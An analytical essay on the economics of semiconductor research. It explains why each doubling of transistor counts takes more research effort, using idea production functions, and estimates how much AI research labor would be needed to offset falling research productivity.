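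They then estimated what an additional dollar of R&D earns. This requires an assumption about obsolescence, the rate at which research results lose their commercial value. At the commonly used rate of 15% a year, the gross annual return rose from 8.8% in the first period to 23.5% in the last. At 30%, it rose from 16.0% to 48.3%.

This increase is puzzling because companies should keep adding research until the last dollar earns only what it costs. That cost depends on the price of research, the interest rate and how fast research loses value through obsolescence. Interest rates had dropped and tax breaks had become more generous, so Ando and colleagues concluded that obsolescence must have risen. As a separate check, they estimated the rate of obsolescence from how much firms cut their own R&D when rivals spent more. The estimate rose from about 12% a year in the first period to 32% in the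 last, with wide margins of error. At these rates, research results keep their value for an average of about eight and three years, respectively.

Faster obsolescence helps explain how research can pay off for each firm without speeding up growth for firms as a group. When a company's new product replaces a rival's, part of the company's sales gain comes at the rival's expense. Ando and colleagues add in a later version of their paper that faster obsolescence also makes research results accumulate more slowly. A firm that spends $100 million a year can sustain a stock of useful research worth about $810 million if 12.3% becomes obsolete each year, but only about $320 million if 31.5% does.

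Rising obsolescence may not fully explain the rise in returns, even on Ando and colleagues' own figures. They compare a 19-percentage-point rise in obsolescence with a rise in returns of 10 to 32 points, depending on which single obsolescence rate is assumed for the whole period. But if obsolescence increased, the calculation should use a low rate for the early years and a high one for the later years. With rates of 10% and then 30%, the gross return rises from 6.4% to 48.3%, an increase of 42 points, which is more than twice the rise in obsolescence.

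Other evidence points the opposite way. Lashkari and Pearce (2026), in *The Anatomy of the U.S. Manufacturing Productivity Slowdown*, studied whole industries as well as firms and adjusted R&D for the wages of skilled workers. Output per hour in US manufacturing grew by about 3.5% a year from 1987 to 2007 and hardly at all from 2010 to 2022, even though firms spent more on research relative to their size. The estimated effect of R&D on an industry's productivity is a third to a half smaller with data through 2022 than with data through 2006.

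Sales that one firm takes from another cancel out in an industry total, so research could pay better for individual firms while doing less for the industry. This can't fully explain the disagreement, because Lashkari and Pearce also find that the effect of research weakens in many of their firm-level estimates (from 0.103 to 0.066 in one version for output per worker). Ando and colleagues find that it strengthens, even among listed companies. The two groups measure productivity and research spending differently, and the question remains open for manufacturing as a whole. Another possibility is that more of the research money goes to the wrong firms. *Did R&D Misallocation Contribute to Slower Growth?* (Lehr, 2026) attributes 32% of the US growth slowdown to this.

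### How much of this applies to chips

Studies of the whole economy can reach different results from studies of a single technology because new fields replace old ones. *The Life Cycle of Ideas* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2026) sorts more than 300,000 economics articles from 1950 to 2020 into 90 topics. A typical topic's share of new articles rose, peaked and declined, while the total number of articles kept growing. Similarly, Fort and colleagues find that manufacturing firms' share of US patenting fell from over 70% in the 1970s to 30% in the 2010s. Rising patents per dollar in software or services are poor evidence of how hard it is to shrink a transistor.

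Ando and colleagues acknowledge that research may become less productive in narrow areas as these are "fished out". Their example is the slowing growth in the number of transistors on a processor as designs approach physical limits. Their argument against Bloom and colleagues is therefore about industry in general, and does little to challenge Bloom and colleagues' result for Moore's law.

The argument about unused ideas is also weaker for chips than for seeds. Bloom and colleagues counted the transistors on processors that companies made, so slow adoption by customers or weak competition for sales would not directly lower the count. Rivalry could still raise research effort, the other half of the calculation. If chip companies spend more on overtaking one another without bringing the next doubling any closer, part of the eighteenfold increase in effort would reflect competition rather than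 a harder technical problem.

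## Why each doubling takes more research

Predicting what more chip research would achieve, whether by people or AI systems, requires a formula that links research effort to progress. Economists call this an idea production function. It calculates a technology's growth rate from the number of researchers and how advanced the technology already is.

### The idea production function

The simplest version assumes that research productivity is constant:

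growth rate of *A* = α × *S*

Here *A* is the level of the technology (for chips, the transistor count), *S* is the number of effective researchers and α is research productivity. If α is constant and 1,000 researchers produce growth of 35% a year, then 2,000 produce 70% a year for as long as they keep working. Bloom and colleagues point out that, with constant productivity, any permanent increase in research permanently raises the growth rate.

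The equation goes back to a 1990 model by the economist Paul Romer. In that model, as Fort and colleagues explain, researchers with twice as many existing ideas to build on find twice as many new ones, so percentage growth stays the same. Romer recognized that a larger stock of ideas might instead make discovery harder, but saw no evidence of this in recent history.

In 1995 Charles Jones, who later worked with Bloom on the Moore's law estimate, proposed a version that allows for this possibility. With the duplication parameter added, it reads:

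growth rate of *A* = α × *A*^(−β) × *S*^λ

As before, β is the diminishing-returns parameter and λ is the duplication parameter, but α now only sets the units. If β is 0 and λ is 1, the equation reduces to Romer's.

For chips, β is about 0.2 when λ is 1. Each doubling of the transistor count then lowers research productivity by 13%, because 2^(−0.2) is about 0.87. The industry needs 15% more researchers to complete the next doubling in the same two years. Over 43 years, or 21.5 doublings, that increase compounds to a factor of about 20. The measured factor of 18 corresponds to a β of 0.19.

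### Why steady progress needs growing effort

Suppose that *A* grows at a steady rate. The left side of the equation then doesn't change from year to year, so the right side can't change either. As *A* grows, the term *A*^(−β) shrinks at β times the growth rate of *A*. The term *S*^λ has to grow just as fast to make up for it:

λ × growth of *S* = β × growth of *A*

growth of *A* = λ × growth of *S* ÷ β

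The long-run rate of progress therefore depends on how fast research effort grows, not on its size. Economists call such models "semi-endogenous" because research inside the model produces the growth, but only a supply of additional researchers from outside the model can sustain it. Bloom and colleagues compare this to the Red Queen's race in *Through the Looking-Glass*, in which Alice has to run just to stay in the same place.

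If chip companies had increased their effort by 3.4% a year instead of 6.8%, transistor counts would eventually have grown by about 17% a year and doubled every four years.

If the number of researchers stops growing, progress slows gradually. With λ at 1 and *S* fixed, the equation implies that the reciprocal of the growth rate rises by β every year. At 35% growth, the reciprocal is 2.86. After 14 years it reaches about 5.7, so growth has fallen to 17.5%, and after 29 years growth is about 12%. A fixed staff would keep improving chips indefinitely, but at an ever slower percentage rate.

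### A steep fall with mild diminishing returns

Research productivity fell by 6.8% a year in chips, compared with 5.3% a year in the US economy as a whole. Companies still spent heavily on chip research, although these rates make it look like an unusually poor field. Bloom and colleagues explain this by comparing the fall in productivity with the progress made over the same period. The table gives figures from the 2017 version of their paper, except for the growth rates for crops, which I calculated from the other two columns.

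| Field | Yearly change in research productivity | Yearly growth of the technology | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | −6.8% | 35% | 0.2 |
| US economy | −5.3% | 1.5% | 3.4 |
| Corn yields | −6.2% to −9.9% | 1.4% | 4.5 to 7.2 |
| Soybean yields | −4.4% to −7.3% | 1.2% | 3.8 to 6.3 |
| Wheat yields | −3.3% to −6.1% | 0.9% | 3.7 to 6.8 |
| Cotton yields | +1.3% to −3.4% | 1.4% | −0.9 to 2.5 |

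Chips have the mildest diminishing returns of all these fields, apart from one of the two estimates for cotton, in which research productivity rose. For the economy, technology means total factor productivity, the output that labor and capital don't explain. At 1.5% a year it takes 46 years to double, and with a β of 3.4 the next doubling at the same pace takes more than ten times the research effort. The transistor count doubles 23 times in 46 years, and each doubling raises the required effort by only 15%. (The published article has a slightly lower β for the economy, 3.1, which doesn't change the comparison.)

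In steady growth with λ at 1, research productivity falls at the same rate as research effort grows, whatever the value of β. It fell quickly in chips because the industry expanded its research quickly. β determines how much progress that expansion produced. Effort growing by 6.8% a year produced 35% annual growth in transistor counts, but with the economy's β of 3.4 it would have produced only 2%. Bloom and colleagues think companies accepted the falling productivity because demand for better chips kept growing, since so many products use them.

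However, part of the contrast comes from the choice of units. If we counted the transistors along one edge of a chip instead of across its whole surface, the number would grow half as fast and β would be 0.4. Doubling the transistor count is also worth much less than doubling the whole economy's productivity. The low β means that transistor counts respond strongly to research, but it doesn't mean that a dollar of chip research is worth 17 times as much as a dollar of other research.

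### What a permanent doubling of effort would do

Suppose the industry doubled its research effort overnight and then let it grow at the usual rate, so that it always had twice as many researchers as it would otherwise have had. To see the effect, we need the transistor count that results from a whole history of research. Erdil and colleagues derive it by solving the equation:

*A*(end)^β − *A*(start)^β = β × α × (sum of *S*^λ over the period)

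Each unit of research adds a fixed amount to *A*^β, where *A* is the transistor count. With β at 0.2, *A*^β is the fifth root of the transistor count. Doubling research in every future year doubles the amount added to the fifth root each year. Eventually the starting value becomes negligible and the fifth root is about twice what it would have been, which makes the transistor count about 2^5, or 32, times as high.

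Thirty-two times as many transistors is five extra doublings, which at two years each puts the industry about ten years ahead of its old schedule. The lead builds up slowly, as the table shows for β = 0.2 and λ = 1.

| Years after the doubling of effort | Growth per year | Transistor count relative to the old trend | Lead over the old trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 1 | 0 years |
| 5 | 54% | 3.6 | 3.7 years |
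| 10 | 47% | 7.7 | 5.8 years |
| 20 | 40% | 17 | 8.0 years |
| 30 | 37% | 23 | 9.0 years |
| Long run | 35% | 32 | 9.9 years |

When the research staff doubles, growth jumps to 70% and then drifts back to 35%, because faster progress brings the industry to problems it would otherwise have met years later. The industry stays ten years ahead of where it would have been. In Romer's version, growth would have stayed at 70%. If λ is 1, an AI system that permanently doubled every researcher's output would have the same effect as doubling the staff.

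The returns to research, *r*, is the number of times the technology eventually doubles when cumulative research input doubles. It equals λ ÷ β, which here is 5.

### What the data can settle

The figures for chips determine only *r*, the ratio of λ to β. Effort grew by about 7% a year and transistor counts by 35%, so *r* is about 5. A λ of 1 with a β of 0.2 fits this, and so does a λ of 0.5 with a β of 0.1. In both cases a permanent doubling of effort eventually multiplies the transistor count by 32, but the gain arrives more slowly with the lower values. Growth first rises only to 49%, and after ten years the count is 3.2 times the old trend instead of 7.7 times. Whether AI can speed up chip progress within a decade therefore depends heavily on λ, which can't be inferred from the history of Moore's law.

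Estimates from other fields don't narrow down the exponent on research effort much. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists earlier studies, many of them using patents, with estimates from 0.10 to 0.85. None of these studies is about chips, and most cover whole countries. Some also imply that a larger stock of ideas makes research easier.

Erdil and colleagues explain that λ and β are hard to separate when a technology and the research behind it both grow steadily, because nobody can tell whether more researchers or an easier problem would have made progress faster. For the whole US economy, the correlation between the two series is 0.974, so the 67 years of data provide about as much information on λ and β separately as three independent years would. Their best estimate of β is 5.4, with a standard error of 2.5. The chip data help even less because Bloom and colleagues set progress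 at 35% every year, so there is no variation in progress to compare with changes in research effort.

The same analysis can't rule out that λ is zero (*p* = 0.13), which would mean that measured research had no influence on US productivity. I don't think this is true of chips, since companies can trace most improvements to particular research projects. But we believe that research drives Moore's law because we know how chips have improved in this way, and the two growth curves add little support.

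Even the ratio can be wrong, because dividing the growth rate of the technology by that of effort works best when both have grown exponentially for a long time. Erdil and colleagues tested this shortcut on Stockfish, a chess program whose developers keep a public record of their experiments. The shortcut gives an *r* of 2.4, while a full statistical fit gives about 0.8. Chip research comes closer to the long exponential growth the shortcut needs, with four decades of fairly steady growth. If the estimate for chips were nevertheless three times too high, a permanent doubling of effort would eventually be worth about three years of progress instead of ten.

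Research spending also depends on the progress it is meant to produce. Chip companies planned their budgets around the next doubling, so the budgets partly reflect how much research each doubling required. They are therefore a reasonable guide to rising difficulty, but a poorer guide to what would have happened if a company had suddenly spent twice as much.

Fort and colleagues make a more basic objection, that someone who picks a new β for every industry and period can make the equation match any data, even if research became less productive for reasons unrelated to the stock of ideas. For Moore's law, β summarizes 43 years in one number but doesn't explain why research productivity fell. How much AI could contribute depends heavily on which explanation is right.

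### Used-up ideas and physical limits

Engineers generally make the easiest improvements first. For example, Moore thought in 1975 that they had already nearly used up the gains from cleverer circuit and device design.

Some easy ways to improve chips run out as parts approach the size of atoms. For decades, engineers improved transistors partly by thinning the insulating layer under the gate. By the mid-2000s this layer was about 1.2 nanometers thick, or roughly five atoms, and current leaked through it. Making it thinner would have wasted too much power, so the next improvement took years of materials research, in which manufacturers developed a replacement layer made with the metal hafnium.

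If β is constant, a technology gets harder to improve at a regular pace, but a physical limit should make each step harder by a growing margin. We can roughly check for such a limit using recent plans. Density grew by about 25% a year up to 2014 on the estimate used earlier, which corresponds to a β of 0.27. If research effort has since grown by only 2.4% a year, the low assumption, then under the equation density growth would have slowed to about 17% a year by 2026. TSMC plans only 9% for its next generation. This is one company and one generation, and firms may have shifted their effort from density to other goals. Still, the gap is what we would expect if chips were approaching a limit.

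New ideas could also have become scarcer because fewer people were looking for them. Publicly funded research has declined as a share of US GDP, and Bloom and colleagues mention this as a possible cause of falling productivity, but they offer no evidence that it contributed to the decline in semiconductors. Any effect on chips would appear late, because basic research takes more than a decade to reach the factory.

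AI can search through far more materials, transistor shapes and circuit layouts than people can, and it may find good ones that people overlooked. It can't remove the limits set by the size of atoms, and laboratories would still have to make and measure the promising candidates. Faster search also uses up the remaining ideas sooner, which is why growth in the example above falls back to 35%. A technology that doesn't rely on silicon CMOS would open up a new supply of easy ideas.

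### The burden of knowledge

Researchers have to learn what others have already discovered before they can add to it. Benjamin Jones argues in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009) that this burden grows as knowledge accumulates. New generations of innovators respond by studying longer and specializing more narrowly. Both responses reduce what one person can do alone, so research increasingly requires teams. As evidence, Bloom and colleagues cite Jones's findings that inventors' age at first patent and the size of research teams have both increased.

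Those findings concern inventors in general. In chips, a handful of engineers designed Intel's first microprocessor in 1971, while a new processor for a top smartphone takes hundreds. Much of this growth reflects the size of the task, since the newer chip has millions of times as many transistors. Specialization is easier to see in the factory, where the steps of a modern process affect one another but nobody is an expert in all of them. The specialists therefore have to spend part of their time explaining their work to each other. The number of pairs who might need to talk grows faster than the group, from 10 pairs among 5 people to 1,225 among 50.

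Longer training alone explains little of the decline. An engineer who begins independent work at 30 instead of 25 and retires at 65 loses 5 of 40 productive years, or 12.5%, while research productivity in chips fell by about 94%. If the burden of knowledge is a major cause, most of the loss must come from narrow expertise and the effort of coordination.

AI is better suited to this problem than to any other on the list. A language model learns from the literature of many specialties at once, and every copy starts with that knowledge, while each new generation of engineers has to learn it again. The same model could check how a proposed change in etching would affect the circuit design, which might otherwise take a meeting of several departments. But much of what process engineers know is a trade secret or was never written down. A model trained only on public papers lacks that knowledge until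 a chip company provides its own records.

### More researchers at the same time

Two of the proposed causes depend on how many people do research at once, so they act through λ. One is duplicated work. Companies competing to develop the next process keep their results secret, and each solves many of the same problems. If three companies do identical research, two thirds of the effort adds nothing to the best available technology.

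Duplication can only explain a decline in productivity if it has increased. In manufacturing it may well have decreased, because far fewer companies develop the most advanced processes today than in the 1970s and 1980s. Duplication could have grown inside companies, where larger departments have more chances to repeat each other's work. I know of no measurement of this for chips.

AI could reduce or increase duplicated research. Copies of a model can share results instantly within a company and keep a complete record of failed experiments, although TSMC could still unknowingly repeat what Samsung has already tried. But thousands of copies of one model may also propose the same few ideas, in which case adding copies would help less than adding people with different backgrounds.

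The other cause is that a growing field may have to hire less able people, and the adjustment for wages may not fully capture this drop in ability. Fort and colleagues cite Ekerdt and Wu's finding that the resulting loss of productivity is temporary and occurs while a rising share of workers moves from production into research. Average ability stops falling once that share levels off, whereas problems that get harder with every doubling keep reducing productivity.

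There is no direct evidence on the ability of new recruits to chip research. If talent is scarce, AI could relieve the shortage in any task it can do well, because every copy of a model is equally capable. The cost of running the model, rather than the supply of gifted people, would then limit research.

### More expensive equipment

Growth models usually assume that research equipment improves as the economy grows. Clancy explains that constant research productivity depends on this, because a fixed number of researchers can sustain percentage growth only if their tools keep improving. In chip research, computers improved enormously, but other tools became much more expensive. A $150 million lithography machine costs as much as 1,500 years of research labor at a wage of $100,000 a year. If a company uses the machine only for research and spreads the cost over five years, it appears in the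 statistics as 300 additional researchers in each of those years.

We can put a rough upper limit on how much equipment and other non-labor costs contributed to the measured rise in effort. In 2021, labor made up 66% of R&D costs at US makers of chips and other components. If it had made up all of them in 1971, spending on labor, measured in years of graduate pay, would have risen 12-fold instead of 18-fold. The true correction is smaller because research in 1971 also needed machines and materials. The correction could be larger in Taiwan and South Korea, where companies do more of the research that requires a factory.

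This calculation leaves out how a shortage of expensive equipment can slow research. Fort and colleagues cite recent work in which researchers and equipment complement each other, so that too little equipment makes ideas harder to find. For example, if engineers are already waiting for machine time to test their ideas, hiring another engineer adds little.

AI adds ideas and analysis. It can choose experiments so that each test wafer provides more information, and simulations can replace some experiments. But AI doesn't add machines, so where waiting for a machine already limits a project, a large increase in AI researchers would mostly lengthen the wait.

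### Research with other goals

A company can do research mainly to protect its market position, for example by patenting designs it doesn't intend to use so that rivals can't use them. Bloom and colleagues list such defensive R&D as a possible explanation for falling research productivity. If defensive projects took up none of the industry's research in 1971 and half of it in 2014, research effort toward better chips rose ninefold instead of eighteenfold.

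Companies also pursue useful goals that a transistor count doesn't capture, such as lower power consumption or chips for cars. Clancy finds it implausible that a shift toward these goals explains the whole decline, because the share of semiconductor research aimed at fitting more transistors on a chip would have had to fall from 100% in 1970 to about 5% in 2015. The narrow estimate, based on semiconductor patents, still shows an eightfold rise. That estimate is consistent with a smaller shift, since patents in the semiconductor class can also be defensive.

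AI can help with research on power consumption as readily as with research on density, and customers would benefit even if transistor counts grew no faster. Defensive research is different because one company's effort cancels another's. If AI makes it cheaper to file patents and design around competitors' patents, every company can do more of both without speeding up the next doubling.

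## How much AI would have to add to offset the decline

If the old pattern continues, each doubling of the transistor count will take about 15% more research effort than the one before. AI could supply the extra effort, but whether that would offset the decline depends on what we want to keep steady. There are three possible goals:

- Steady progress: chips keep improving by 35% a year even though companies hire no more researchers.
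- Steady output per person: the rate of progress divided by the number of human researchers stops falling.
- Steady output per dollar: the rate of progress divided by all research effort, including AI, stops falling.

An industry that makes steady progress with a fixed staff has steady output per person. But output per person can also stay steady while progress slows, as when an industry halves its staff and improves its chips half as fast.

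Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by dividing the whole R&D budget by the wage, so a dollar spent on AI counts the same as a dollar spent on salaries or test wafers. Research productivity by this measure would stop falling only if output per dollar held steady.

### Why the price of AI matters

Suppose 1,000 people do all of today's chip research. The work needed to keep chips improving by 35% a year grows by 6.8% a year, the staff stays at 1,000, and AI does the additional work. The table gives work in researcher-years. The last three columns show research effort at three prices for AI work.

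| Years from now | Work needed | Work done by AI | Effort if AI costs as much as people | Effort if AI costs a tenth as much | Effort if AI starts at the same cost and gets 6.8% cheaper a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 1,970 | 970 | 1,970 | 1,100 | 1,490 |
| 20 | 3,900 | 2,900 | 3,900 | 1,290 | 1,740 |
| 40 | 15,200 | 14,200 | 15,200 | 2,420 | 1,930 |

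Progress and output per person hold steady at all three prices. But if AI work costs as much as human work, research effort rises 15-fold in 40 years, as it would with people alone, and output per dollar falls 15-fold. A constant discount on AI work only delays these changes. At a tenth of the price of human work, spending on AI is small at first, but after 40 years it exceeds spending on people, and total effort is still growing by more than 4% a year.

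Output per dollar stops falling only if the price of AI work relative to wages drops at least as fast as the amount of AI work needed rises, which is 6.8% a year. Spending on AI then levels off, and in the last column it never exceeds spending on people.

AI prices have fallen much faster than that. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of performance on standard tests has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. But the total cost of running those tests has stayed flat or risen, because developers keep moving to larger models. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* argues that high running costs may not last, since any given capability soon gets cheaper.

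In chip research, using AI to check a layout against a fixed set of rules should get cheaper every year. But finding the next transistor material may always require the newest and most expensive model, in which case the cost of AI work would fall more slowly than the price of a given level of AI capability.

Cheaper AI lowers the cost of research effort but doesn't make new ideas easier to find. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) separate these effects by adjusting research spending for the prices of everything it buys, including computing. The same spending therefore counts as more effort when computing gets cheaper. In the last column of the table, the cost of AI levels off but the amount of AI work keeps growing. By this measure, effort would keep rising and research productivity would keep falling. Cunningham and colleagues add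 that no existing price index suits AI research, because computing gets cheaper quickly while wages do not.

### The growth rate AI has to match

If the human staff stays fixed, AI has to raise total research effort by 6.8% a year indefinitely, doubling it about every ten years. In the first year, AI must add work equal to about 7% of what the staff does. After ten years it must do about as much as the whole staff, and after 20 years almost three times as much.

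The 6.8% holds for any λ, as long as AI systems duplicate work as much as people do. It also applies only if the industry is still on its old path, but TSMC's plans imply that density will grow by only 9% a year, compared with an estimated 25% before 2014. If λ is 1, getting back to 25% would take an immediate 2.8-fold rise in effort, followed by growth of 6.8% a year. With the earlier β of 0.27 for density, holding density growth at 9% would take effort growth of only 0.27 × 9% ≈ 2.4% a year. Both growth rates are too low if chips are approaching a physical limit, since β would then be rising.

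### What a one-off gain is worth

Suppose that AI permanently multiplies the output of every researcher by a factor *m* but doesn't improve any further. To find out how many years of growth in effort this replaces, we can ask how long effort would take to grow by the same factor at the usual rate:

*e*^(0.068 × years) = *m*

years = ln(*m*) ÷ 0.068

A 20% gain (*m* = 1.2) replaces about 3 years of growth in effort, a doubling replaces 10, and a tenfold gain replaces 34. Because the relationship is logarithmic, each further doubling of *m* adds another 10 years.

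The factor *m* has to measure progress, which counts of papers or lines of code can greatly overstate. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences, which found that researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers as others. Setting *m* = 3 in the formula would give 16 years. But the AI users may have been more productive to begin with, and the same study linked AI to 22% less engagement between scientists and a 4.6% narrower range of topics, which suggests more duplicated work. Castellacci and colleagues conclude that there is good evidence of gains by individual researchers, but not that science as a whole has sped up.

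A one-off gain makes progress jump at once and then slow down, so the benefit isn't spread evenly over the years it replaces. If the human staff keeps growing by 6.8% a year, progress sinks back toward its old rate of 35%, as in the earlier example of a doubled staff. If the staff stays fixed, progress falls below 35% and keeps falling. The table shows yearly growth in transistor counts with a fixed staff, using λ = 1 and β = 0.2. (With β rounded to 0.2, steady progress takes 7% more effort a year rather than 6.8%.) The last two columns show AI that keeps adding effort.

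| Years from now | No AI | One-off doubling | One-off tenfold gain | AI raises total effort by 7% a year | AI raises total effort by 14% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 70% | 350% | 35% | 35% |
| 5 | 26% | 41% | 78% | 35% | 47% |
| 10 | 21% | 29% | 44% | 35% | 56% |
| 20 | 15% | 18% | 23% | 35% | 66% |
| 30 | 11% | 13% | 16% | 35% | 69% |

After a one-off doubling, growth returns to 35% in about seven years. In that time the industry doubles the transistor count five times, which would have taken ten years at the old pace. This matches the ten years given by the formula, but the industry gets the progress sooner.

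Steady growth in AI's contribution soon matters more than a one-off gain. An industry whose effort grows by 14% a year starts at the old pace but overtakes one with a single tenfold gain within ten years, and its growth approaches 70% a year.

The model is no longer realistic at a tenfold gain. Growth of 350% a year would mean a doubling every ten weeks, but a wafer for an advanced chip spends 14 to 20 weeks in the factory. Engineers would have to complete a doubling before seeing the results of a single full experiment.

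### How fast AI capacity is growing

AI research capacity can grow because companies install more computing power or because each unit of computing power does more work. The AI chips sold each year have recently provided about 2.5 times as much computing power as those sold the year before, according to *Data Insights* (October 2026) from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Epoch AI puts the growth in 2023 at roughly sixfold. These figures are for newly added capacity, but if the additions keep growing at a constant rate, total capacity will eventually grow at that rate too.

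*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates that the amount of work AI does per unit of computing also grows about 2.5-fold a year, with a plausible range of 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold. The figure relies mainly on how quickly the computing needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions has fallen. It also draws on three estimates based on the computing needed to train models. None of these estimates comes from chip engineering.

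Together, the two central figures imply that AI capacity grows about sixfold a year. At that rate, it would grow 18-fold in about 19 months, an increase that took chip research 43 years. Even with no additional computing, the low estimate for efficiency gives about six times the required growth rate of 6.8%.

More computing power helps maintain steady progress and raise output per person, but because it costs money, it doesn't necessarily raise output per dollar. Efficiency gains help with all three. Tadepalli compares them to "population growth for AI labor" because they let the same computers do the work of more researchers. If computing power and efficiency stay fixed, a better model that can take on more tasks only spreads the same capacity over more of them. Like a human staff of fixed size, it can't keep up exponential progress forever.

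How long efficiency can keep growing depends on AI research, which also has diminishing returns. Tadepalli estimates that research input at leading AI companies grows about 2.4-fold a year and that each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient.

These estimates imply that if AI companies kept their research input at today's level and got no further help from AI, efficiency would still grow fast enough for chip companies for several years. With λ at 1, growth would fall below the required 6.8% a year after about 15 years, by which time AI would be about 16 times as efficient as today. On the low estimate, this would happen after about six years.

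AI research could also sustain its own growth. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that once AI can do all AI research, efficiency gains at the current pace would expand the automated workforce 100-fold within months or years. For comparison, research effort in the whole US economy rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the early 2000s, according to Bloom and colleagues.

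The evidence that AI progress can sustain itself is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this would require each one-point rise on an index of AI capabilities to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the recent effect is about 9% and rising. AI progress becomes self-sustaining in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, and slow growth in efficiency is the most likely obstacle. Offsetting the decline in chip research productivity requires much less. An AI workforce that doubled every ten years would be enough, as long as AI could do the work.

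### Two readings of the same decline

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) think AI may well outweigh the growing difficulty of research. In *From AGI to ASI*, they list this difficulty among the things that might slow AI progress once machines match people at most mental tasks, citing the 18-fold rise in chip research. But they argue that a company could run about 20 times as many AI researchers within hours by taking computing power from other uses, or within weeks by installing more. They conclude that the problem is "perhaps only a minor friction".

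They also estimate that an 18-fold increase would take little more than a year at constant cost, since the effective amount of computing grows about tenfold a year. But they acknowledge that this growth includes rising investment. Without it, they estimate that the cost of a fixed AI workload falls by a factor of at least four a year, so an 18-fold increase at constant cost would take about two years. That is still far faster than chips have historically improved.

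The weaker assumption in this comparison is that more AI researchers would produce proportionally more research. Running 18 times as many AI researchers raises total research effort 18-fold only if AI already does nearly all the work. If AI does 10% of the work, total effort rises to 0.9 + 18 × 0.1 = 2.7 times its old level, which replaces about 15 years of growth in effort rather than 42.

A sudden expansion would also cause more duplication than the gradual one that chip companies went through. With λ at 0.5, an 18-fold rise in effort produces only about 4.2 times the output. The historical figure of 18 also includes spending on machines and materials, whereas Genewein and colleagues limit their argument to the thinking part of research and note that AI systems doing research would still have to run experiments.

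Sceptics see falling research productivity as a warning that AI progress may slow too. They argue that research productivity across the economy halves about every 13 years, and that the end of Moore's law is a sign of a general slowdown. If researchers have already made the easy discoveries, growth from AI could soon weaken as well. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) presents this argument in a survey of the debate but doesn't adopt it as a forecast.

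Falling research productivity alone does not support that conclusion. When productivity halves every 13 years, research effort has to grow by 5.3% a year to keep progress steady, and for decades it grew fast enough. Bloom and colleagues find that research productivity in the US economy fell 41-fold from the 1930s to the early 2000s, while the economy's growth rate fell by less than half. Chips show the same pattern up to 2014. The later slowdown in chip density growth fits the sceptical view better, but it came when research effort at US chip makers was growing by only about 2.4% a year.

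Fisher and Severini also report an argument by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI trained on human examples will mostly reproduce what people already do. Later results have weakened this argument in fields where computers can check the answers. Genewein and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2026 proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time under an outside force, a result no human had provided for the AI to copy. The argument is also weak for chip design, where many ideas can be checked in simulation. It is stronger for factory research, where researchers have to finish a wafer to get the answer.

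Fisher and Severini compare the growth of bottlenecks with the growth of innovations. Progress stagnates if bottlenecks grow faster, stays steady if the two keep pace, and accelerates if innovations grow faster. For chips, research effort must grow 6.8% a year to keep progress steady, and AI capacity is growing far faster than that. The sceptics' best remaining argument is that a slow-moving field can hold back every field that depends on it. AI could produce new circuit designs every day, but a chip company would still have to wait for a factory process that can make them.

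## How slow research steps limit the gain from AI

A chip company that lets AI lay out its circuits still has to make the chips and test them. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones describe research as a set of tasks that are all necessary and can replace one another only to a limited extent. For example, better circuit diagrams can't make up for a wafer that nobody has etched. Progress then depends mostly on the tasks that are hardest to improve, which economists call weak links. In chip research, these are the slow steps that AI speeds up little, and they limit overall progress.

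The idea goes back to the economist William Baumol, who observed in 1967 that industries with fast-growing productivity, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while slower ones take up more of it. Similarly, as AI makes calculation cheaper, research spending can shift from calculation to the steps that cost as much as before.

### The ceiling when some tasks become free

Suppose a research project costs $100 million, of which $30 million pays for tasks that AI can do. Suppose also that every project needs the same amount of each task, so that more of one can't replace any of another. If AI then does its tasks for free, a project costs $70 million. The old budget pays for 100 ÷ 70 = 1.43 times as many projects, a gain of 43%. If *s* is the share of costs that becomes free, then

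highest possible output ÷ present output = 1 ÷ (1 − *s*)

This is a ceiling because the cost of the AI tasks can't fall below zero. Most of the gain comes from the first cost reductions. If those tasks become ten times cheaper, a project costs $73 million and output rises by 37%. Further improvements in AI at those tasks can add at most another 6 percentage points.

The formula assumes that no task can replace another. Economists measure how far tasks can do so by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If one task becomes 10% cheaper relative to the others, researchers use roughly σ × 10% more of it relative to the others. Let *p* be the price of the AI tasks, which is 1 today and 0 when they are free. The cost of a unit of research, compared with today, is then

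[*s* × *p*^(1−σ) + (1 − *s*)]^(1/(1−σ))

When *p* is 0 and σ is below 1, the first term disappears, so the same budget produces

[1 ÷ (1 − *s*)]^(1/(1−σ))

times as much research. With 30% of costs free, this is 1.43 if σ is 0, about 1.66 if σ is 0.3 and 2.04 if σ is 0.5. At a σ of 1 or more there is no ceiling, because enough free work can make up for any shortage of the rest.

The formula also assumes that the company spends the money it saves on more of the slow steps. If it keeps spending $70 million on them, the exponent becomes σ/(1−σ). The gain is then zero if σ is 0, 17% if σ is 0.3 and 43% if σ is 0.5. The gain is therefore 43% under two different sets of assumptions, but it can be much larger or smaller under others.

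*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones 2025) cites estimates for hundreds of scientific and technological fields that imply a typical σ of about 0.5. These estimates come from differences between the people on a team, so they are only indirect evidence about AI. Jones also notes that computers already do arithmetic vastly faster than people, yet economics and particle physics haven't sped up to match. In chip research, too, simulation software improved enormously while measured research productivity fell.

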